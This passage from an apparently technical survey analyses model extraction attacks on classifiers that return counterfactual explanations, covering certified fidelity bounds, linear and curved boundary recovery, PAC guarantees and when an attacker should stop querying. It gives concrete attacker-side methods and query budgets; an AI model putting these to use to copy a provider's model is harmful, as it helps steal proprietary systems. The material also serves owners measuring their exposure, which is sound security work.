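A globally optimal counterfactual guarantees the label of part of the region, even when the region stays open. Suppose the oracle answers the query $x$ with the nearest counterfactual in the region, at distance $r$. Then every point of the region closer than $r$ to $x$ has the label $f(x)$, because a point with a different label would have been a nearer counterfactual.

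In the unit-square example, the first query is (0.5, 0.5) and its counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4). This proves that the disc of radius 0.1 around the query is all A, an area of $\pi\times 0.1^2\approx 0.031$. It proves nothing outside the disc, because a target made of many small boxes could follow the disc's edge and differ from the surrogate everywhere beyond it.

The argument doesn't hold for locally optimal counterfactuals. In the three-tree forest, the refused applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 80 had a locally optimal counterfactual at a distance of 30, but the nearest approved applicant was 22.4 away. A ball of radius 30 around the refused applicant would therefore include some approved applicants. Local optimality only rules out closer counterfactuals within some small distance of the one found, and the attacker doesn't know that distance.

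The ball describes only the target, so it raises the bound on fidelity only where the surrogate gives the same label. Right after the cut, the surrogate does so throughout the ball if the counterfactual differs from the query $x$ in a single feature. That feature differs by exactly $r$, while every point inside the ball differs from $x$ by less than $r$ in every feature, so the entire ball lies on the query's side of the cut.

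If the counterfactual differs in two features, the ball can cross both cuts. For the refused applicant above, the globally optimal counterfactual has an income just above 30 and a debt of 60, so TRA cuts at both values. The ball contains an applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 80. The answer proves that this applicant is refused, but they fall in a piece that contains neither the centre nor the counterfactual, which TRA may label "approve".

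Later queries can cause the same problem by relabelling part of an older ball. The attacker can let the stored balls overrule the tree, or count only the parts where the two agree. For the unit-square example they always agree, and the bound improves as follows:

| Queries | Closed regions only | Closed regions and balls | Actual uniform fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.143 | 1.00 |
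| 3 | 0.40 | 0.543 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Balls can occasionally save a query as well. In the one-feature example from the previous section, the first two answers prove that everything from 0.40 to 0.60 and from 0.20 to 0.40 is A. Together these intervals cover one of the final regions, so an attacker who tracked them could close that region without querying it and finish in 10 queries instead of 11.

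### Choosing the distribution

The bound holds for every distribution $D$, because which regions are closed doesn't depend on $D$. The distribution only determines how much each region counts. In the one-feature example, largest-first order had closed 80% of the input space after four queries, but only 30% of real inputs fell there. An attacker who wants to serve customers with the copy would care about the 30%. Calculating it requires knowing how real inputs are distributed, and a sample of them gives only an estimate.

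Measuring by volume needs no data, but it needs limits on every feature. Suppose the attacker has closed the region of incomes above 50. That is half of the range if incomes run from 0 to 100 and 95% if they run from 0 to 1,000, although the attacker knows the same thing about the target in both cases. TRA already needs these limits to find the centre of each region, and its guarantees do not cover inputs outside them.

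Categories cause a different problem. *One-hot encoding* replaces a category with one yes-or-no column for each possible value, and exactly one of them is "yes" for any real input. In the US census data that Khouna and colleagues use, four categories become 34 columns, which have $2^{34}$, or about 17 billion, combinations. At most $9\times9\times8\times8=5{,}184$ of these describe a possible person, however the 34 values are divided among the four categories. If $D$ treated the columns as independent, at most one combination in 3.3 million would be valid, and the certified share would be measured almost entirely on impossible people. It is better to draw a value for each category and then encode it.

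A counterfactual that changes one category differs from the query in two columns, since one switches off and another switches on. The single-feature condition still holds, because any valid input with a different category is at least as far from the query as the counterfactual is. Every valid input inside the ball therefore has the query's category and lies on the query's side of both cuts.

With many features, even the largest ball covers little of the input space. The largest ball that fits in the unit square covers 79% of it, but in the unit cube this share falls to 16% with five features and 0.25% with ten. A region that spans half the range of each of ten features has less than 0.1% of the volume. Real inputs usually cluster, so either kind of region may contain a far larger share of the inputs than of the volume.

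### If the target is linear

TRA assumes only that the boundaries run parallel to the axes, and more can be proved under stronger assumptions. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) studies targets with a single flat boundary, including logistic regression, which return "yes" if $a^\top x\ge b$ and "no" otherwise. It examines which labels an arbitrary set of answers already determines. An interrupted attacker faces the same question, though the paper doesn't discuss interruption.

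With labels alone, the parameters that fit the answers form the set

$$U=\{(a,b):\ a^\top x_i\le b \text{ for every "no"},\ \ a^\top x_i\ge b\text{ for every "yes"}\}.$$

A new input $\bar x$ must be a "no" if the largest value of $a^\top\bar x-b$ over this set is at most 0, and a "yes" if the smallest value is at least 0 (leaving aside points exactly on the boundary). Both are linear programs, which a computer can solve quickly. There is also an equivalent test that doesn't mention the parameters. The input $\bar x$ must be a "no" if there are weights $u_i\ge 0$ with

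$$\sum_{\text{no}}u_i-\sum_{\text{yes}}u_i=1,\qquad \sum_{\text{no}}u_i x_i-\sum_{\text{yes}}u_i x_i=\bar x.$$

If all the "yes" weights are zero, $\bar x$ is a weighted average of refused applicants. Positive "yes" weights extend the region away from the approved applicants. For example, if a linear lender refuses an income of 20 and approves 40, the weights 2 and 1 give $2\times20-40=0$, so the lender must also refuse an income of 0. If it approved both 0 and 40, it would have to approve 20, which lies between them.

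Each globally optimal counterfactual $x'_j$ of a query $x_j$ adds two conditions. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, so $a^\top x'_j=b$, and the whole ball around $x_j$ that reaches to $x'_j$ lies on the query's side. As before, the second condition proves the labels inside the ball, but with a linear target it also restricts the entire boundary.

How much it restricts the boundary depends on the distance that the oracle minimises. Applying these conditions to the first answer in the unit-square example gives the following shares:

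| Assumed target | Distance | Share of the square proved |
|---|---|---|
| Any axis-parallel model | Sum of the changes in each feature | 2% |
| Any axis-parallel model | Straight line | 3.1% |
| Linear | Sum of the changes in each feature | 51% |
| Linear | Straight line | 100% |

The straight-line ball is round, so only one flat boundary can touch it at a given point. When distance is the sum of the changes, the ball is a diamond, and many boundaries can pass through one of its corners without cutting into it. Otto and colleagues prove this in general. If the distance is differentiable, meaning that its balls have no corners or edges, one counterfactual reveals the boundary. For straight-line distance, the recovered parameters are

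$$\hat a=\frac{x'-x}{\lVert x'-x\rVert},\qquad \hat b=\hat a^\top x',$$

and the query's label shows which side is which.

Otherwise, the attacker collects points on the boundary until there are enough to determine it. For $p$ features, $p+1$ counterfactuals are normally enough, or up to $2p-1$ if the first few queries land exactly on the boundary. With 50 features, the attacker normally needs 51 queries instead of one. In one of the paper's examples, the boundary is $2x_1-x_2=3$ and distance is the largest change in any feature. The queries (3, 0) and (−1, 1) return (2, 1) and (1, −1), and the line through these two points is the boundary. An attacker cut off before collecting enough points can still use the test above to find which labels are certain.

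These results need exact counterfactuals and freely chosen continuous inputs. Otto and colleagues don't cover categorical features, features that can't change, or heuristic oracles. Robust counterfactuals, which stay valid after small changes, require extra label queries. Wang and colleagues handle one kind of inexact counterfactual, which goes past the boundary until the model reaches a set level of confidence. Such a counterfactual and its own counterfactual together recover a linear model with 100% agreement. They leave nonlinear models open.

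The proof holds only if its assumption is true. The target in the unit-square example isn't linear, so an attacker who believed it was would consider the copy perfect after one query, when its fidelity was 0.82.

### Curved boundaries

Many targets have curved boundaries. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* proves several results for them. The first assumes that the approved region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two approved inputs never leaves it, and that its boundary has a continuous second derivative. The line from a query to its nearest counterfactual then meets the boundary at a right angle, so the attacker can find the plane tangent to the boundary at that counterfactual. After $n$ random queries, these planes enclose the approved region in a many-sided shape that the attacker can use as the surrogate.

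As the number of queries $n$ grows, the expected uniform fidelity approaches $1-\epsilon$, where the error $\epsilon$ shrinks at the rate $n^{-2/(d-1)}$ for $d$ features. With two features, doubling the number of queries cuts the error to a quarter. With 11 features, the attacker needs 32 times as many queries to halve it. This is only a long-run rate, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum fidelity after, say, 50 queries. But convexity provides a certificate at any time, because the classifier must refuse every point beyond any one of the planes.

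This certificate does not hold for trees because their regions are often not convex. For the refused applicant in the three-tree forest, the plane through the nearest counterfactual would wrongly certify that an applicant with an income of 55 and a debt of 90 is refused, when the forest approves everyone with an income above 50.

A second result drops convexity and covers ReLU networks, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces. Divide the input space into small cells and suppose that the boundary is flat within each cell it crosses. One nearest counterfactual per cell is then enough, and with $n$ uniformly random queries

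$$\Pr[\text{reconstruction}]\ge 1-k(1-v)^n.$$

Here $k$ is the number of cells the boundary crosses. Each of these cells contains the nearest counterfactuals for some region of queries, and $v$ is the volume of the smallest such region. The chance that all $n$ queries miss a given cell is at most $(1-v)^n$, and summing over the $k$ cells gives the bound.

If $k=100$ and $v=0.001$, the attacker needs about 7,600 queries for a 95% chance of success. Below about 4,600 queries, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing, so it is little use to an attacker who is cut off early. The attacker also doesn't know $k$ or $v$, and the paper lists as a limitation that it doesn't describe them exactly.

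The third result doesn't require the counterfactuals to be the nearest ones. It assumes that the probabilities $m$ and $\tilde m$ returned by target and surrogate are locally *Lipschitz*, meaning that nearby inputs can't have very different outputs. In the neighbourhood of each input, the outputs change by at most $\gamma_m$ and $\gamma_{\tilde m}$ per unit of distance. If the two models agree at every counterfactual, and every point $x$ on the target's boundary is within $\delta$ of one, then on that boundary

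$$|\tilde m(x)-m(x)|\le(\gamma_m+\gamma_{\tilde m})\,\delta.$$

With both constants equal to 2 and $\delta=0.05$, the outputs differ by at most 0.2. The target's output at the boundary is 0.5, so the surrogate's output there is between 0.3 and 0.7. This bound doesn't guarantee a minimum fidelity, because the surrogate could return the wrong label over a wide strip if its output changes slowly there.

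The result motivates Counterfactual Clamping, the method for services that explain only refusals. The attacker trains on ordinary answers as usual, but treats each counterfactual $w$ as a point where the approval probability should be at least $k$, normally 0.5 (this $k$ is unrelated to the number of cells). With $L$ as cross-entropy, the standard training loss, and $h(k)$ as the value of $L$ when the prediction is exactly $k$, the loss for a counterfactual is

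$$\begin{cases}L(\tilde m(w),k)-h(k)&\text{if }\tilde m(w)\le k,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The surrogate incurs no further loss on a counterfactual once it places it on the approved side, whereas CF keeps training the surrogate towards a probability near 1, which shifts its boundary. With 400 queries to small neural networks, clamping the loss in this way raised average test fidelity from 91% to 94% on US census records and from 89% to 99% on credit card data. Clamping worked less well when the counterfactuals were far from the boundary. With a generator that favours realistic counterfactuals, it reached a uniform fidelity of 78% after 200 queries, compared with 85% for CF.

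A tree isn't Lipschitz at its thresholds. The lender's classifier changes from "refuse" to "approve" between incomes of 30 and 30.001, and the gap can be arbitrarily small, so no finite $\gamma$ is large enough. The paper acknowledges this limitation, and Khouna and colleagues point out that the guarantees don't cover tree-based models. Clamping may still work well on a tree, but the result isn't guaranteed.

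### Probably approximately correct copies

A more general kind of guarantee allows for a small error and a small chance of failure. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, base their definition on *PAC* learning, short for "probably approximately correct". An attack with $q$ queries achieves $\epsilon$-extraction with confidence $1-\delta$ if, for every target in a known class,

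$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Err}(\hat f)\le\epsilon\big]\ge1-\delta.$$

The probability comes from the attacker's own random choices. If the error is the share of inputs on which the two models disagree, the guarantee is a fidelity of at least $1-\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Suppose a lender uses only an income threshold. The attacker queries random real applicants and sets the surrogate's threshold at the highest income refused so far. The surrogate is wrong only for incomes between its own threshold and the true one. Its error can exceed 5% only if no query fell among the 5% of applicants just below the true threshold. With 59 queries, the chance of this is $0.95^{59}$, just under 5%. So the attacker can be 95% confident that the surrogate's fidelity is at least 95%, without knowing how applicants' incomes are distributed.

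This also gives a guarantee at every earlier point. At 95% confidence, the error after $q$ queries is at most $1-0.05^{1/q}$, which is 26% after 10 queries and 1% after 299. The guarantee holds if the timing of the interruption doesn't depend on the answers. An attacker who decides when to stop based on the answers needs a stricter bound.

Random queries are inefficient, as the binary search in the first section showed. The number of random examples needed to learn a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions grows roughly as $d/\epsilon$, while active learning needs roughly $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ under some assumptions about the data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that any active learner that may invent its own queries is also an extraction attack, with the same $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and number of queries. In their experiment with 64 features, 900 label-only queries recovered a flat boundary to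 within an error of $10^{-4}$.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure this error as the distance between the two models' weight vectors after scaling both to length 1. They don't use the share of inputs on which the models disagree, because invented queries don't follow the distribution of real data. If inputs were equally likely in every direction, an error of $10^{-4}$ would mean disagreement on about 0.003% of them. But if all the real inputs lay in the thin wedge between the two boundaries, the models would disagree on every one.

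For trees with yes-or-no features, Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour that uses only labels. With probability $1-\delta$, it reaches a uniform error of at most $\epsilon$. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, the number of nodes, $1/\epsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. This is consistent with the earlier finding that labels can't prove a region uniform, because a PAC copy may miss a box smaller than $\epsilon$.

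The heuristic oracle that Khouna and colleagues tried with TRA can also support this kind of guarantee. It closes a region only if 1,000 random points in it all have the same label. If more than 0.3% of the region had another label, the chance of all 1,000 points matching would be below 5%. To be 95% confident about 40 closed regions at once, the attacker has to allow for up to about 0.7% of each region having another label.

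Shafran and colleagues question how much active learning explains the success of published attacks. They mention reports of copying a neural network with around 1,000 queries and a large language classifier with around 2,000, and note that active learning research reports weaker results in such settings. If model extraction and active learning were equivalent, attacks shouldn't do so much better. The researchers suspect that most of the difference comes from the attackers' access to good data. PAC bounds for flat boundaries and small trees therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that large networks can be copied with as few queries.

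### Comparing the guarantees

| Guarantee | What it requires | What an interrupted attacker can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Certain for particular inputs (closed regions, balls, labels that a linear target must give) | Truthful answers and the right model class | Which inputs the surrogate has right |
| Probable on average (PAC) | The right model class and a stated measure of error | A minimum fidelity, at a chosen confidence |
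| Dependent on the boundary's shape (convex, piecewise flat or Lipschitz) | Assumptions about the shape, often with unknown constants | For convex targets, some certain labels, and otherwise usually no number |

An attacker who wants to replace the service mostly cares about average performance, so a PAC bound is more useful than a certified share, which may stay at zero even when the copy is already perfect. An attacker doing reconnaissance may need to know how the target treats one particular applicant. A closed region containing the applicant answers this, but a fidelity of 95% doesn't, because the applicant could be among the 5% for whom the copy and the target disagree.

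## When has the surrogate reached its target fidelity?

An attacker who wants a copy with, say, 99% fidelity has to decide when to stop querying. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) defines an attack as obtaining, within $q$ queries, a surrogate whose fidelity on a validation set is at least $t$. To check this, the attacker needs the target's labels for the validation set, which are only available through more queries. In their main experiments, Chandrasekaran and colleagues stop when the surrogate's weights are within a set distance of the target's. This works for evaluating an extraction algorithm, but a real attacker doesn't have the target's weights.

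Four other rules are open to an attacker, who could stop when:

- the certified share reaches the target fidelity,
- the surrogate passes a test on random inputs,
- successive surrogates no longer differ, or
- the next query costs more than it is worth.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a version of the successive-surrogates rule on extraction attacks. The sample sizes for random tests and the corrections for repeated testing come from statistics. The certified-share rule follows from the proof behind TRA, but nobody seems to have tested it at a partial target. The cost rule also seems to be untested on attacks.

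### Stopping at a certified share

For a target fidelity $\varphi$, the attacker stops at the first $q$ with

$$c_D(q)\ge\varphi.$$

Fidelity is never below the certified share, so a surrogate that satisfies the rule has reached its target fidelity as long as the oracle has answered correctly. The rule needs no extra queries. Khouna and colleagues run TRA until its queue is empty, which is equivalent to using the same rule with $\varphi=1$.

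However, the attacker may stop much too late. In the one-feature example used to compare exploration orders, the surrogate's uniform fidelity was at least 0.90 from the first query. With a target of only 0.80, the attacker would still continue for 4 queries in largest-first order, 5 in breadth-first, 10 in data-weighted and all 11 in depth-first.

An approximate copy may also take almost as many queries as an exact one. Suppose TRA would end with 1,000 regions of equal weight, and each cut divides one region in two. To certify 95% of the inputs, the attacker has to close 950 regions. If another region is still open, there are at least 951 regions, which took at least 950 cuts to create. The closures and cuts together take at least 1,900 queries, compared with 1,999 for an exact copy. The attacker saves more queries if a few big regions contain most of the inputs and those are closed first.

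To certify fidelity on real data, the attacker has to estimate what share of real inputs fall in closed regions. This estimate requires no labels, so the attacker can use all the real inputs it has.

### Testing on fresh random inputs

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes a basic extraction attack whose last step is to compare the surrogate with the target on held-out queries. To use this comparison as a stopping rule, the attacker needs to know how many agreements are enough.

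Suppose the surrogate's fidelity is below $\varphi$. The chance that it agrees with the target on all of $n$ random inputs is then less than $\varphi^n$. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting such a surrogate at or below $\delta$, the attacker needs

$$\varphi^n\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\varphi}.$$

For $\varphi=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$ this gives 299. After 299 consecutive agreements, the attacker can claim a fidelity of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence.

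The test often rejects surrogates that are good enough. One with a fidelity of 0.995 has only a 22% chance of having no misses on 299 inputs, and even one with 0.999 fails about a quarter of the time. If the attacker instead plans for 473 inputs and allows one miss, the 0.995 surrogate's chance of passing rises to 32%.

An attacker who wants to know the fidelity, and not just whether it clears a threshold, needs far more answers. Let $\hat F$ be the share of agreements among $n$ random inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of values between 0 and 1, says that

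$$\Pr\big[\hat F-F_D\ge\epsilon\big]\le e^{-2n\epsilon^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

is enough to make $\hat F-\epsilon$ a lower bound on fidelity with confidence $1-\delta$. For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, $n$ is about 14,980, or 50 times as many as the test without misses. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover surrogates that agree with the target half the time, for which the results vary most. A surrogate with a fidelity near 1 gives much steadier results, but the inequality makes no use of this.

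All these queries come out of the same budget as the attack. TRA needed about 74 queries to copy and verify the five-tree COMPAS forest, so testing an unfinished copy with 299 inputs would take four times as many queries as finishing it. For the target with 1,000 equal regions, 299 queries is far fewer than the 1,900 needed to certify 95%. The size of the test depends on the target fidelity and the confidence, while the number of queries needed for certification grows with the complexity of the model.

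An attacker using TRA can combine the two methods by testing only the open regions. If the certified share is $c$ and the surrogate agrees with the target on a share $F_{\text{open}}$ of the remaining inputs, its fidelity is $c+(1-c)F_{\text{open}}$. It therefore reaches $\varphi$ if

$$F_{\text{open}}\ge\frac{\varphi-c}{1-c}.$$

If 80% of the inputs are certified and the target fidelity is 0.99, the surrogate only has to match the classifier on 95% of the rest. Showing this takes 59 agreements instead of 299, as long as the attacker draws the test inputs from $D$ and keeps only those in open regions.

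The test inputs have to be new, because a surrogate usually does well on the answers it was trained on. They also have to be random, because an attacker who used an uncertainty rule has collected mostly inputs near the boundary, which aren't representative. The test result depends on the distribution the inputs are drawn from, just as fidelity does. The surrogate in the first section that used only the lender's income threshold was right on 98% of real applicants and 72% of the square, so it could easily pass a test for 95% fidelity on real applicants and would almost certainly fail one on uniform points.

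### Testing more than once

Each test of the surrogate's fidelity can pass falsely, so the risk of stopping too early grows with the number of tests. An attacker who doesn't know in advance when the surrogate will be good enough will naturally test it from time to time and stop at the first pass. Suppose the fidelity stays just below 0.99 and the attacker tests 20 times, with 299 new inputs each time. The chance of at least one false pass is about $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, even though each test has 95% confidence.

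If the attacker plans 20 tests beforehand, the simplest correction is to divide the allowed error among them. Each test then gets an error of $0.05/20=0.0025$, and the required number of agreements is

$$\frac{\ln 0.0025}{\ln 0.99}\approx 596.1,$$

which rounds up to 597. Twenty times as many tests therefore only require each one to be twice as long, because the required number grows with the logarithm of the allowed error.

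| Target fidelity | One test, no misses | One test, at most one miss | Each of 20 tests, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 117 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 597 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 5,989 |

Twenty tests of 597 inputs would take 11,940 queries if they all ran to the end, but the attacker can stop a test the first time the surrogate disagrees with the classifier. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.90 typically fails after about ten inputs.

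Labelling 597 inputs once and using them for all 20 tests takes even fewer queries. The chances of a false pass still add up to at most 5%, even though the tests share their inputs. This holds only if the attacker uses the answers solely to decide whether to stop. If the attacker corrects the surrogate on the inputs it got wrong, the next surrogate will do better on the test set than elsewhere, and the guarantee is lost. Labelling the test set also delays the attack. An attacker who does it first and loses access after 600 queries will have had only three queries for building the surrogate.

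If the number of tests isn't known beforehand either, the attacker can allow an error of $\delta/(k(k+1))$ for the $k$-th test, since these fractions add up to at most $\delta$ however many tests there are. With a target of 0.99, the first test needs 368 agreements and the twentieth needs 900.

*Confidence sequences* allow an attacker to look after every single answer. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed them for situations such as online experiments, where companies often watch the results continuously but calculate intervals meant for a fixed sample size. A confidence sequence gives an interval $CI_t$ for the unknown quantity $\theta_t$ after each observation, such that

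$$\Pr\big[\theta_t\in CI_t\ \text{for every } t\ge1\big]\ge1-\alpha.$$

An ordinary confidence interval guarantees coverage only for one $t$ chosen in advance. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that the stronger guarantee puts "for every $t$" inside the probability statement, so the stated probability applies to coverage at all $t$ simultaneously.

For a single surrogate tested on random inputs, one of the bounds by Howard and colleagues becomes

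$$\hat F_t\pm0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t)+0.72\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{t}}.$$

The original constant is 1.7, and it halves here because every test result is 0 or 1. With $\alpha=0.05$, the attacker needs about 45,400 answers for a margin of 0.01 on both sides. A two-sided Hoeffding interval needs about 18,450, but the attacker may calculate it only once, at the planned end. Howard and colleagues recommend the 1.7 formula only where simplicity is vital. They also give a tighter bound that is at most twice as wide as the usual fixed-sample interval over a wide range of sample sizes. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) extends the idea to problems where exact guarantees aren't available, but an attacker who only counts agreements doesn't need it.

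Howard and colleagues also show that the guarantee holds at any random time, whatever determines it. The interval is therefore still valid if the provider closes the account because of the answers it has just given. The PAC bounds for interrupted attacks didn't cover this case.

If the attacker keeps improving the surrogate during the test, the interval is for the average fidelity of all the surrogates tested so far. For example, if the attacker tests a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.80 on 500 inputs and an improved one with 0.99 on another 500, the interval is for 0.895. This is merely pessimistic while fidelity is rising, but the fidelity of TRA's surrogate can fall after a cut, and the average may then be higher than the current value. To get a bound for the current surrogate, the attacker has to start a new sequence and allow for the number of sequences started.

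### Stopping when successive surrogates agree

Active learning poses a similar problem, because every label costs money there too. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker (2014), in *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions*, avoid the cost of a labelled test set by comparing each model's predictions with its predecessor's on 2,000 unlabelled examples, which they call the stop set. In an extraction attack, this comparison requires no queries.

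Simple percentages of agreement can mislead if one label is common. Two surrogates that each refuse 95% of applicants, independently of each other, would agree on $0.95^2+0.05^2=90.5\%$ of them by chance. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker therefore use Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e},$$

where $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two surrogates agree on 98% of the stop set, $\kappa$ is only 0.79. The attacker stops when the average $\kappa$ over the last three pairs of surrogates exceeds 0.99. In this example, that allows about two disagreements per 2,000 applicants, while with two equally common labels it would allow ten.

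In its original setting, the method stopped after an average of 2,152 labels across 11 text datasets. The full datasets had 28,509 on average. Its average F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was 81.7, compared with 81.3 for training on everything. It did worse than full training on some datasets, scoring 82.4 instead of 84.3 at recognising names of DNA in biology papers. A rival rule based on the model's confidence sometimes did much worse. On a collection of newsgroup messages, it stopped after 181 labels with an F-measure of 18, compared with 55 for training on everything.

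Later work supports the method, provided the stop set is well chosen. *Stopping Active Learning based on Predicted Change of F Measure* (2019) cites results by Beatty and others showing that stopping rules based on unlabelled data, like this one, are more effective than those based on labelled data. *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2022) finds that a random, unbiased stop set works best, and that the method then saves many labels and produces better models than confidence-based rules. Some researchers had used the remaining unlabelled examples as the stop set, but these become less representative as active learning removes the most informative ones.

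Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried a version of this rule in extraction attacks on targets with a flat boundary. They stopped when the surrogate's weights had moved by no more than a small threshold in each of the last $N$ steps. The table compares this with continuing until the surrogate's weights were within 0.001 of the target's.

| Dataset | Queries to reach an error of 0.001 | Queries with $N=10$ | Error at that point |
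|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 300 | 241 | 0.0047 |
| Adult Income | 135 | 117 | 0.0019 |
| Digits | 700 | 493 | 0.0077 |
| Wine | 135 | 120 | 0.0016 |

The rule saved between 11% and 30% of the queries, but the largest saving came with an error nearly eight times the goal. Waiting longer hardly helped. On Digits, $N=20$ took ten more queries and reduced the error only from 0.0077 to 0.0073. With a different extraction algorithm, the rule failed completely because successive surrogates always differed too much. These tests are small and use the simplest kind of target, so they provide little evidence about trees or neural networks.

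What agreement between surrogates can show is limited in any case. Two surrogates can differ in whether they match the target only on inputs where they differ from each other, so

$$\big|F_D(q+1)-F_D(q)\big|\le\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f_{q+1}(x)\ne\hat f_q(x)\big].$$

If successive surrogates rarely disagree, the fidelity curve is nearly flat at that point. It may be flat at 0.99 or at 0.60.

The rule stops too early for the lender that also refuses everyone with an income above 95. Suppose the attacker chooses queries near the surrogate's boundary and has found the thresholds at an income of 30 and a debt of 60. Each new query barely moves these thresholds, so successive surrogates agree on the entire stop set and $\kappa$ reaches 1. The attacker stops with a uniform fidelity of 0.97, having never queried the strip where the lender refuses high earners with low debts. About 60 of the 2,000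 applicants in a uniform stop set lie in that strip, but all the surrogates approve them, and the attacker never gets the target's labels for them. A bigger stop set wouldn't reveal the error, but a random test of 299 labelled inputs almost certainly would, since the chance that they all miss the strip is about 1 in 9,000.

TRA makes such false plateaus common, because a query that closes a region usually changes no labels. In the one-feature example, the third and fourth queries in largest-first order each close a region. An attacker whose rule is to stop after two queries without a change would stop at a fidelity of 0.90, although the next three queries would raise it to 1.00.

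Ishibashi and Hino (2020), in *Stopping criterion for active learning based on deterministic generalization bounds*, replace the stop set with a bound on how much the model's expected error can fall between two steps. Their method needs a model that represents its uncertainty as a probability distribution $q$ over possible functions. If $S$ is the data before a new label and $S'$ the data after it, and the loss lies between $a$ and $b$, the expected error falls by at most

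$$D_{KL}\big[q(f|S)\,\|\,q(f|S')\big]+2\ln\frac{e^a+e^b}{2}-a-b.$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new label has changed the distribution. The attacker can calculate it without any test labels.

The remaining terms don't shrink as the attack proceeds. For losses between 0 and 1 they come to about 0.24, so the bound can never show that the next label will improve the error by less than 24 points. Ishibashi and Hino use a runs test to decide whether the bounds have settled, rather than comparing the bound with a threshold. The test checks whether the order of a sequence looks random, and they acknowledge that they haven't established when it is the most powerful choice. Like agreement on a stop set, the test looks for a plateau, so it could similarly mislead an attacker who never queries the strip of refused high earners.

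### Stopping when the next query costs too much

The cost rule doesn't need a target fidelity. Let $p$ be the price of a query, and let $v$ be what the attacker would pay to raise fidelity from 0 to 1, assuming that every point is worth the same. The attacker stops when

$$v\cdot\mathbb E\big[F_D(q+1)-F_D(q)\big]<p.$$

Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that some active learners stop for economic reasons, but they don't test such a rule. Their price of $0.0001 per query can be applied to the results of Liang and colleagues for randomly chosen face photos. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 queries raised fidelity by 4 points and would cost $0.31 at that price, or about 8 cents a point. Using the rest of the pool raised it by another 3 points and would cost $0.81, or 27 cents a point. An attacker who values a point at 15 cents should therefore stop at around 4,096 queries. At such prices, though,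 most attackers would run out of queries or lose patience before cost became a concern.

The hard part is estimating the expected gain. If the attacker extrapolates from recent gains, the rule works when returns diminish steadily and fails when they don't. Take the invented attack B from the first section, whose fidelity was 55% after 100 queries, 60% after 250 and 100% after 1,000. An attacker who wants at least 1 point for every 20 queries would stop at 250, because the last 150 queries brought only 5 points. But the next 750 would have brought 40 points, which is better than the attacker's minimum. The attacker should therefore continue if there is any number of further queries $k$ for which

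$$v\cdot\mathbb E\big[F_D(q+k)-F_D(q)\big]>kp.$$

With TRA, the attacker can avoid guessing, because a query can't raise fidelity by more than the share of inputs in the region it examines. Later regions are pieces of the ones now open, so none of them will be larger than the largest open region $R_{\max}$. If

$$v\cdot\Pr_{x\sim D}[x\in R_{\max}]<p,$$

then no further series of queries can pay for itself. For example, if a perfect copy is worth $1,000 and each query costs 10 cents, the attacker can safely stop once no open region holds as much as 0.01% of the inputs. This is a late stopping point, because most queries gain far less than the maximum.

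Treating every point of fidelity as equally valuable makes more sense for an attacker stealing the model than for one doing reconnaissance. If the copy is useless until it covers one particular group of applicants, a query's value depends on whether it concerns that group, and average fidelity is the wrong measure of the copy's value.

### The same tests in an owner's hands

An owner who wants to know how exposed a model is can run all of these tests with an almost unlimited supply of labels. The owner can build the surrogate that a customer's queries would allow and compare it with the real model on a million random inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error in the measured fidelity is then about 0.0012 at 95% confidence. Testing 1,000 successive surrogates on the same inputs widens the margin only to 0.0022, so the owner can plot almost the whole fidelity curve.

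The owner may also want to know how much of the risk comes from offering explanations. *SoK* points out that many studies change the attack's method at the same time as they add explanations, so their results don't isolate the effect. It proposes comparing the same attacker with and without the explanations $e$, while keeping the prediction output $o$, the background knowledge $K$ and the query budget $Q$ fixed:

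$$\Delta=M(A\mid o,e,K,Q)-M(A\mid o,K,Q).$$

Here $M$ measures how well the attack $A$ succeeds, such as its fidelity. The owner can instead fix the fidelity and compare how many queries each attack uses. Both attacks then need the same stopping rule, preferably a random test. If the attack with counterfactuals stopped at a certified share of 0.95 and the one with labels alone stopped at a plateau, part of the difference in queries would come from the stopping rules.

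## How good are intermediate surrogates in experiments?

Khouna and colleagues trained 225 tree-based classifiers, attacked them with TRA and with older attacks, and measured the surrogates' fidelity as the attacks ran. On average, TRA's unfinished copies were closer to the target than those of CF and DualCF after any given number of queries. The results below come from the July 2025 version of their NeurIPS 2025 paper, which they revised again that October.

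### The targets and the attacks

All the targets choose between two labels. Khouna and colleagues mention six datasets in their text, but their table and plots cover five:

| Dataset | Subject | Records | Features after encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Incomes in the US census | 45,222 | 41 |
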